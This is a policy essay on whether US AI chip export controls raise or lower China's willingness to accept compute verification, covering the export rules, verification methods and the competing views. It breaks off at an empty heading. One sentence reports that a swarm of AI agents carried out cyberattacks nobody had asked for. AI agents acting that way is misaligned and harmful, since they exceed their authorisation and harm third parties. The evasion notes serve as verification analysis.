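# Whether denying China advanced chips makes it more or less willing to accept verification of its AI computing power

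## Chip controls, compute verification and what acceptance would mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Over roughly the same period, researchers have worked out how one state could check another's claims about how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they are doing. These checks are called compute verification, "compute" being short for computing power. Analysts disagree about whether the restrictions make China more or less willing to accept verification. On the leverage view, they make China more willing, because Washington can offer relief (lifting or easing the restrictions) in return for inspections. On the distrust view, they make China less willing, because they breed suspicion and speed up Chinese chipmaking. On the other-causes view, chip policy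 makes little difference, and China's willingness depends on secrecy, reciprocity and fear of AI itself.

An AI agreement that left out China's chips would have a large gap. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China has about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, while the United States has 72%. For an agreement, China's share matters less than whether its chips are enough to build a dangerous system. Epoch's figures imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. That would support about forty projects of 50,000 H100-equivalents each. Leaving out China's chips could also make other countries less willing to accept limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may refuse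 to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust that others are doing the same.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one situation in which China's willingness to accept verification would matter much less. If export controls and very strong security around American models kept the most advanced AI inside the United States, Washington could regulate it alone, at least for a while.

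### What an AI chip does, and why chips are easier to count than software

An AI chip is built to multiply and add large tables of numbers very fast, running thousands of calculations at once. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In training, the chips repeatedly run batches of data through the model, adjusting the weights a little after each one to improve the results. In inference, they use the finished weights to answer requests. Training a leading model takes so much arithmetic that developers typically need tens of thousands of chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with the buildings, cooling, power supply and fast networks to keep them working together.

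Chips are easier to track than software. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy, and a researcher can carry a better training method in their head, but an inspector can count chips and add up their rated speeds to get a single figure for computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that large numbers of chips are detectable and that their supply chain is concentrated, which leaves few places where new chips could enter circulation uncounted.

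This advantage could shrink if developers learn to do more with fewer chips, because smaller stocks would then matter and inspectors would have more of them to find. Distributed training, which links separate sites so they work as one, has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres.

### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

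"Chip denial" here means legal limits on selling China advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and related memory, or on renting it computing power abroad. It began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule on advanced computing chips and semiconductor manufacturing. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions that stayed just under the limits. A year later BIS revised the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an alert from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the main changes as new technical parameters, a duty to notify BIS of exports of certain chips just below the threshold, and measures against circumvention. From 17 November 2023,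 companies headquartered in China also needed a licence for their operations in other countries. BIS repeated this requirement to exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment that foreign firms produce with American technology, and it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

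In 2025 the US both tightened and loosened its chip controls. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made to fit the 2023 limits, by requiring a licence for it. In May it announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). That summer it agreed to grant the H20 licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

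The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned that decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence, to case-by-case review. Several of the conditions are already a mild form of verification. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places. BIS also reserved the right to confirm the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include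 a visit to a Chinese data centre but do not have to.

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one, because controls on physical exports did not cover computing power sold over the internet from, say, Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) traces this gap through several bills in Congress. BIS moved to close it on 16 November 2026 with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision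 of its arithmetic. That is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule, which is small for a modern data centre. Operators already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because Commerce sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

The November rule took effect on the 19th and did not change the H200 decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the next day that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, though Chinese orders had been few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

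### A ladder of verification measures

Proposals for compute verification range from location reporting by the chip itself to on-site inspection of chip factories. They differ in intrusiveness, meaning how much a check reveals or touches. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten measures that BIS could have working within about a year, and its ratings guide the lower part of the order used here. The upper part is open to argument, because a well-designed check on what chips compute might reveal less than an on-site inspection.

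**Location reports.** Each advanced AI chip carries a unique cryptographic key that can prove its identity. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip uses its key to sign a reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check confirms that a particular chip is somewhere in a broad region, but not what the chip is computing. It does not work while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse. A determined state could also cheat by extracting the key, taking over one of the servers or using unusually fast private lines. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method highly effective and estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.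 Nvidia is building a version of it, and in March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips.

A **declared inventory** is a list of an owner's chips, with their serial numbers and sites. On its own, the list only commits the owner to a statement that a later check could contradict. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres in one of its pre-approval programmes. BIS could test a list without entering the building by making random return requests. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had moved them to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

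An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer to confirm that an exported item is in the right place and held by the right party. In China, such visits need the agreement of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The officials compare serial numbers with export records, so a visit confirms what happened to one shipment and little else at the site. The officials can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring inspectors to test that the equipment runs and, where time allows, to have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

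**Data-centre inspection** widens the check from a shipment to a whole facility. Inspectors count every AI chip in the building, whoever made it, and may install cameras to confirm that none is removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. It confirms the stock only at sites that inspectors know about. Early nuclear inspections had the same limit. They relied heavily on visits to individual facilities, which contributed to inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

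**Checks on what a chip is computing.** Counting chips cannot show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into confirming that the declared uses of chips are true and permitted, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. For declared uses, a verifier could re-run samples of the work on a computer that both sides trust, or tap the network between chips and compare the traffic with the declaration. For undeclared uses at a known site, a verifier could compare the verified work with the site's total computing capacity. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 equal fewer than 280 chips running all month, far too few for a large training run.

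Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until research advances substantially. They think staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers, by contrast, could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that does not require inspecting anyone's code. It physically limits the data that can flow into and out of small groups of chips, 128 in their example, so that each group can run a finished model but cannot join a big training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that all such checks apply only to monitored chips and would therefore miss a secret data centre.

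**Inspection of chip factories.** Monitoring a factory confirms how many chips it makes, and every other count starts from that number. For Nvidia's chips, sales and export records give a rough count. Chips that China makes for itself leave no such record abroad, so outsiders would have to rely on China's own declaration, intelligence estimates or access to the plants. Factory access is the most intrusive step because it exposes the chip industry itself, which China is trying to build up under American pressure. Even then, the count would cover only chips made after monitoring began.

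### Three things that acceptance could mean

China could agree to almost any of these measures under very different bargains, and much of the disagreement about its willingness to do so comes from failing to distinguish between those bargains.

The narrowest form of verification China could accept is monitoring of imported American chips. The buyer agrees to location reports or visits as a condition of sale, and can end the arrangement by buying elsewhere. The January 2026 rule and the Chip Security Act are both of this kind. Such monitoring would miss much of China's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main supplier of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, measured by the chips' rated speed. Monitoring would also miss smuggled chips, which their owners are unlikely to declare. Epoch's median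 estimate is that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An AI agreement would need to monitor all chips, including Chinese-made ones. A company cannot grant this as a term of purchase. The Chinese state would have to order its own firms to open their records and perhaps their factories to inspection, and it would have to find some way to deal with smuggled chips. Washington does not sell the Chinese-made chips, so it cannot make monitoring a condition of sale. It does claim some legal authority over their use. Miller & Chevalier notes that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. Such a warning may deter buyers, but it does not give inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

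Under mutual monitoring, the United States would submit to the same checks as China. Scher and Thiergart have this case in mind when they suggest reading their work as an answer to how the two countries could verify each other's compliance. Because 72% of the computing power is in the United States, most of the chips to be counted would be there too, and the outcome would depend as much on American consent as on Chinese consent.

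Evidence about one of these bargains may not apply to another. A Chinese cloud company that lets Nvidia's software report where its H200s are has shown that it wants H200s, but not whether Beijing would admit foreigners to a Huawei supplier's plant. Similarly, a Chinese refusal of one-sided American visits is weak evidence that China would reject a reciprocal arrangement, since it may be objecting to the one-sidedness. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls are a good place to test tools that a later international agreement could use. That is plausible for the tools, because a location report works the same way whoever asked for it, but consent depends on who is asking, what they offer and whether they accept the same treatment.

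## The view that denial gives China a reason to accept inspections

The leverage view holds that denying China chips gives Washington something to offer in exchange for inspections. If Chinese companies could buy as many American chips as they wanted, Beijing would gain no chips by opening its data centres to inspectors. The stronger part of the argument is that denial also worsens China's prospects if there is no deal.

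One advocate, who works on export control policy, argues from basic negotiation that China will agree to a mutual pause in AI development only if the alternative, an unregulated race, is worse. Chip controls make China expect to lose that race, so a verified mutual pause becomes attractive. If Washington equalised access to chips first, China would be in a good position to race and would have no reason to pause. On this view, the controls are like weapons that a state gives up as part of an arms control treaty, not before it.

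An inequality makes the moving parts easier to see. China accepts inspections when

*D + pA − I > R*

Here *D* is the value to China of a deal that limits AI on both sides, *A* is the value of the chips it would get under the deal, and *p* is the probability Beijing assigns to the chips arriving. *I* is the harm to China from being inspected, including any secrets that inspectors learn. *R* is the value to China of continuing to race without a deal. Denial raises *A* from zero and lowers *R*, while selling the chips in advance does the opposite. People who hold the distrust view can accept all of this and still expect denial to make China less willing to accept inspections, because they think it also lowers *p* and raises *I*.

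How much leverage China's demand for chips gives Washington depends on what Washington wants in return. Letting imported H200s report their location would be a small concession, so the wish to buy them may be enough to secure it. Something roughly similar happened in 2022, when China let American end-use checks resume after Washington threatened tighter restrictions on companies it could not check. Opening Huawei's suppliers to foreign inspectors would be a much larger concession. Beijing would probably have to fear the race itself before it agreed to that, and *R* would have to be most of its reason for agreeing.

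### Whether the diplomatic cost is "already priced in"

The same advocate accepts that the controls damage the trust any agreement needs, but argues that this damage has already been done, because the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022. On this view, easing the controls now would restore little trust and would give up the advantage they created.

China's response to the H20 chip gives this view some support. At a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing in December 2025, published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, the China specialist Rush Doshi said that China had not asked for the H20 and that its government thanked Washington for the good faith shown in releasing it. Beijing then kept the chip out, which Doshi interprets as a successful attempt to get a better one. The episode is weak evidence, though, because Washington had asked for nothing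 in return.

The claim is weaker as a defence of new controls. Washington has kept changing the rules, and China cannot have adjusted to a restriction before it existed, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access. At most, the argument supports keeping the existing controls until there is a treaty, and each new one needs its own defence. Critics also reply that ending an unfriendly act restores some trust, even if less than never having committed it.

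### Who holds the view, and what they would offer China

The most developed version of the trade is a treaty proposed by Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. This "Secure Chips Agreement" would do for advanced chips roughly what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. An international agency would certify countries that properly regulate their most powerful AI systems, and only those countries could import the best chips. The agreement would begin by giving each chip a unique identifier and a registry entry. It would then add, in order, random audits of who holds the chips, security features on the chips, and a link to the agency's wider monitoring.

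Belfield thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. The nuclear dual-use goods that suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield applies the same incentive to companies within countries, which could not accumulate enough chips for a leading model if they refused oversight. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if AI progress came to depend less on computing power.

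Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of combining chip denial with an offer to outsiders. He proposes that a coalition of democracies offer rivals the benefits of AI in exchange for giving up the race. Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", according to the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests.

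In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described the idea in more detail. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would make membership as attractive as possible and make the disadvantages of staying out clear. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

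Meeting those standards would require much more of China than accepting inspections. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, so China would have to change how it governs. Amodei also wants the coalition even if some countries never join, because it would put democracies in the strongest position to contain and outcompete them. Denial is therefore only partly a bargaining position, since Amodei would favour it even if he thought China would never accept inspectors.

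Amodei's later statements come closer to a bargain over verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and companies in democracies would agree on common limits. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

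The same essay called for Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry responded by attacking the essay. Amodei has since said he would support a full pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Anthropic's own version of this condition, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each be able to verify that the others had stopped.

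Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make the threat more explicit in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Amodei, who also wants to keep the controls for now, says a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. If Goldstein and Salib are right, Beijing would refuse a deal that froze that lead in place. In the inequality, *D* would be too low for any realistic pressure to make up the difference.

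*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, illustrates what the trade could achieve. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations used to train a model. Verifiers would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The draft makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other, so it does not require much goodwill to remain after the controls.

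### Export enforcement as practice for an agreement

Another argument for the controls, independent of any pressure on China, is that enforcing them means the United States has to find out where chips are and who is using them, and a later AI agreement would need the same information. Avellar and Grunewald favour using enforcement to test tools for such an agreement, and point out that a method can be worth having even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

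Controls could also give companies a reason to make their chips easier to verify. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes looser restrictions for chips that better resist smuggling and misuse. BIS would specify in advance which properties qualify, and American companies would compete to provide them. The Chip Security Act would instead mandate location checks and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

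However, little of this practice involves checking what chips are used for. Of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald assess, six concern where chips are, two concern who has them, and two concern their use. One of the last two compares a customer's declared use with its line of business, and they rate its effectiveness as low. The other audits how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer, and they rate its effectiveness as medium. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would need much better checks on use, and export enforcement does little to develop them.

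BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald would rely heavily on exporters to do the checking and, if BIS sets up an accreditation scheme, on independent auditors. These auditors could build up useful skills, but Beijing might well see anyone the American government had accredited as an American inspector, so a treaty would probably need a different body. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies may be better practice for a treaty in one respect, because it would get American companies used to being inspected themselves.

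So far, the practice is also weakest inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions attached to H200 licences remain hard to audit and enforce once the chips are there.

Supporters can add that denial leaves less to inspect, because a country with two million chips is easier to check than one with ten million. This is true if the chips are on record, but the controls also created the smuggling trade. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for thirteen projects of 50,000 H100-equivalents each. If the United States had sold those chips openly, China would have at least as much computing power, but Nvidia would have records of the sales. Avellar and Grunewald themselves say that diverted chips complicate later verification, because nobody can easily track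 or reclaim them, and they want better enforcement for this reason. Location checks could stop the hidden stock from growing, but they would not reveal the chips already in it.

### What has to be true for the leverage to work

Denying China advanced chips can lead to inspections only if Washington wants to trade chip access for inspections, China cannot replace the chips for some time, and Beijing believes it would get access in return.

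American governments have shown little interest in trading chips for inspections. Jake Sullivan, who helped to design the controls as President Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". If that is the policy, the controls still make the race harder for China, but they offer it no chips in return for cooperation. Under President Trump the controls became negotiable, although in trade talks. Doshi told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Washington made the H200 decision more or less unilaterally, weeks after Trump and Xi had met, and not as part of a trade bargain. The licence conditions that followed did not require China to open the rest of its computing power to inspection.

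The usual answer is that a later government could use the leverage if it wanted to. Even critics who think that neither administration meant to seek a pause accept that the controls give a future one more to bargain with. Some groups are trying to make that bargaining happen sooner. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown in AI development at their AI dialogue that month. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to regulate AI at home first and then try to extend the rules abroad. The group had earlier published a plan in which an international agreement came first.

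Waiting makes the offer less valuable as China's own chips improve. Chris McGuire, another speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, thought there was still time. Huawei's published plans showed no chip as capable as the H200 in use until 2028. McGuire estimated that the best American chip had about five times the performance of China's best, and he expected the gap to grow to about twenty times within two years because China could not buy the tools to make better chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up.

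McGuire's figures compare single chips, but China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei is already China's main chip supplier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Michael Horowitz, also at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, took a middle position, saying that export controls generally delay a country but do not stop it from eventually succeeding.

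In the June essay, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If he is right, and if AI is now accelerating as he believes, China could lose the race long before it catches up in chips. Beijing would have to believe this too for it to be a reason to accept inspections. Doshi thinks Beijing regards AI as transformative, but that doesn't mean it expects a decisive defeat within a few years.

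Even so, if 2028 is about right, American leverage is strongest while much of the equipment for checking what chips are computing does not yet exist. A deal reached soon would have to rely on cruder methods, such as counting chips and interviewing staff. Waiting for better methods would mean negotiating when China needs American chips less.

Finally, Beijing would have to expect to get the chips and to keep getting them. The advocate's comparison with arms control suggests an exchange in stages, with Washington lifting controls as China carries out its side. Belfield's scheme would also help, because an international agency would decide which countries qualified. Other proposals would make China's access less certain. Jessica Brandt told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that renting computing power to China would be better than selling it chips, because the United States could cut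 off access at any stage and negotiate again at each renewal. Renting would preserve American leverage after a deal, but it would also give China less reason to exchange access for inspections that it could not undo.

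## The view that denial makes China refuse

The distrust view holds that chip denial makes China less willing to accept compute verification, even though it gives Washington something to trade. Its supporters argue that denial persuades Beijing that the United States wants to hold China back, so inspections look like another way to do that. They also argue that denial brings money and political support to Chinese chipmakers, who benefit when American chips stay out, and pushes China to manage without those chips, which makes access to them less valuable to it. Finally, they argue that denial makes disclosure risky, because Washington could use what inspectors learn to design the next restriction.

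In the inequality *D + pA − I > R*, China's progress with its own chips lowers *A*, the value of American chips, while suspicion and fear of disclosure raise *I*, the harm China expects from inspection. Any of the four effects could exist without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

### Inspections as a tool of containment

Chinese officials can readily find signs that Washington wants to keep China behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the export controls are mainly about the pursuit of advanced AI rather than semiconductors. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China. An official in Beijing who believes such statements could easily see a count of Chinese chips as a way for Washington to check how well the controls are working.

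Chinese scholars seem to have published little on verifying computing power (算力核查), so their views have to be inferred from their writing on related subjects. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that American safety terms such as "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy, "giving export controls a respectable name". Dong says it is hard to tell the two purposes apart when the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor.

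Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), extend this suspicion to arms control. They describe the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as an attempt to build a "technology blockade circle" by dividing countries into camps and using traditional arms-control methods. They also warn that discussing AI in nuclear terms may remind countries of the limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty put on latecomers, and so encourage them to race ahead before any rules exist. This is a serious problem for Belfield's proposed agreement, which deliberately copies the treaty. But some of their objections don't depend on American motives. They think AI spreads too easily, through algorithms and open models, for controls designed around materials and facilities to work, and they would presumably still think so if Washington lifted every restriction on chips.

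*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, published in March 2026 by Fudan University's centre on global AI governance, is the Chinese criticism that comes closest to addressing inspections. It examines a draft BIS rule on worldwide chip sales. Under the draft, a foreign company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed American approval before applying for a licence. It would have had to disclose the purpose of its data centre, who was renting the computing power and the architecture of the models. The paper calls this "a largely one-way transparency requirement". It adds that routine end-use checks, with American officials examining servers and operating logs, would directly challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and make its data centres look like an American "enclave".

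Washington withdrew the draft that same month, and the Fudan authors had in mind hosts in Europe and Southeast Asia. China would probably object at least as strongly to the same terms. But the complaint is about checks that one government imposes on others, so we can't infer from it how China would respond to an arrangement that opened American data centres too.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second analysis from the same Fudan University centre, deals with China directly. It argues that, from Beijing's perspective, accepting the American testing and revenue-sharing required by the H200's licence conditions could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Sending the chips through the United States for testing also increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, months after Beijing had summoned Nvidia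 over alleged security risks in the H20. The paper concludes that China is "unlikely to accept 'conditional approval' as a substitute for fair market access". If this is right, Washington could not simply add inspections to the licence conditions, which would be the easiest way to trade chips for inspections.

If suspicion of American motives is the main obstacle, China should care more about who runs a check than about how much it reveals. It might reject a modest American check but still consider a more intrusive one that both countries had designed and had to accept. Some Chinese experts do make this distinction. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, favours a mutual exchange of safety-incident reports and methods for evaluating models. But according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's May 2026 survey of expert views,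 she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States defines alone.

Dong's position is harder to reconcile with the distrust view, because she regards American safety language as cover for export controls but still wants verification. She thinks that people who want to rebuild trust before cooperating have the order wrong, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. She wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and suggests cryptographic methods that prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. However, she is writing about testing AI models, and an outside test of a model is easier to accept than a foreign inspector in a chip factory.

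### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials condemned American technology restrictions throughout 2026. In April the Foreign Ministry urged Washington to stop "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026), and in July it strongly opposed technological blockades in AI (Sputnik, *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI*, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Ministry responded to American threats of sanctions over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It called the threats a typical form of "AI hegemony" (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November, after reports that a Chinese university had obtained H200 chips, the Foreign Ministry said its position on American chip exports was "consistent" and objected to Washington's "overstretching of the concept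 of national security" (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

None of these statements made AI talks conditional on ending chip controls. The Commerce Ministry's July statement ended by asking for more dialogue. When the Foreign Ministry confirmed in May that the two governments would hold AI talks, its remarks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) did not mention chips. The first round took place in late September, while the controls were still in force. Ambassador Xie Feng said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and would meet again in November, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

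Xie came closer to linking the two subjects in a June speech to the US-China Business Council. TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026) reported that he called for good use of the AI dialogue and asked American companies to help break down barriers in technology, markets and industry. He did not threaten to withhold cooperation if the barriers stayed.

These statements are evidence against the strongest form of the distrust view, that China will refuse to discuss AI risks until the controls end. They fit a weaker form, that China will talk but won't admit inspectors. An incident channel reveals nothing about how many chips China has. Fudan University's May analysis calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. If officials share that view, chips could become a much bigger obstacle once the talks turn to inspections.

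### Chipmakers that gain from exclusion

*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Chinese developers had good commercial reasons to stay with Nvidia, because its CUDA software was mature and much easier to use than Huawei's alternative. The controls gave them their own reason to want Huawei to succeed, because Washington could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips at any time.

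Partial relief does not remove that reason. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Rhodium expected Chinese companies to buy it and keep investing in Huawei anyway. It also pointed out that if Washington permits better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, China can force further relief by supporting Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which Rhodium thought would encourage Beijing's hardliners to push harder for self-reliance. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University.

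If this mechanism is right, Beijing will protect its chipmakers from American competition even when Washington allows the sales. Some evidence supports this. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred installing H20s, whether or not anyone enforced them. Orders for the H200 have been weak, and Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own". The Fudan authors dispute this and put more of the blame on Washington's licence conditions.

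The mechanism also implies that chipmakers and their allies in government will oppose a deal that trades inspections for chips, because the chipmakers would lose customers and might have to open their factories to inspectors. This is an inference, since neither Rhodium nor the Fudan centre reports any such lobbying. The industry's interests also depend on what Washington offers. Looser restrictions on chipmaking tools would help Huawei and its chip manufacturer, SMIC, but hurt Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, which have gained from the restrictions. Some Chinese chip companies that would not support a deal for H200s might therefore support one for tools.

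### A less valuable offer

Chatham House argues against using chip controls as a bargaining tool, mainly because AI itself is changing. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, better designs and more efficient ways of running them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a highly competitive model cheaply through better memory management and synthetic data. Countries also compete to spread AI quickly through their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It would add other layers of control, such as limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud and what users can do with them.

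If that is right, access to American chips is worth less to China, and racing without a deal is more attractive. But the same argument weakens the case for compute verification. If China can build dangerous AI with few chips, the United States learns less from counting China's chips and should concede less for the right to count them. Chatham House does not discuss inspections, and it accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

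DeepSeek is also weaker evidence of Chinese independence than it looks. Rhodium Group points out that the company trained its model on Nvidia chips that China could no longer legally buy. Su and Jia, who see DeepSeek as a sign that blockades backfire, concede that it does not necessarily show that China is breaking through the American blockade. Chinese practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2026 repeatedly described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

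If this mechanism is at work, China's willingness to make concessions for American chips should fall as its own chips improve. If Beijing turns down good American chips while its developers are still short of them, the chips' declining value cannot fully explain the refusal, and suspicion or a wish to protect Chinese industry becomes a more likely reason.

### Disclosure as a guide to the next restriction

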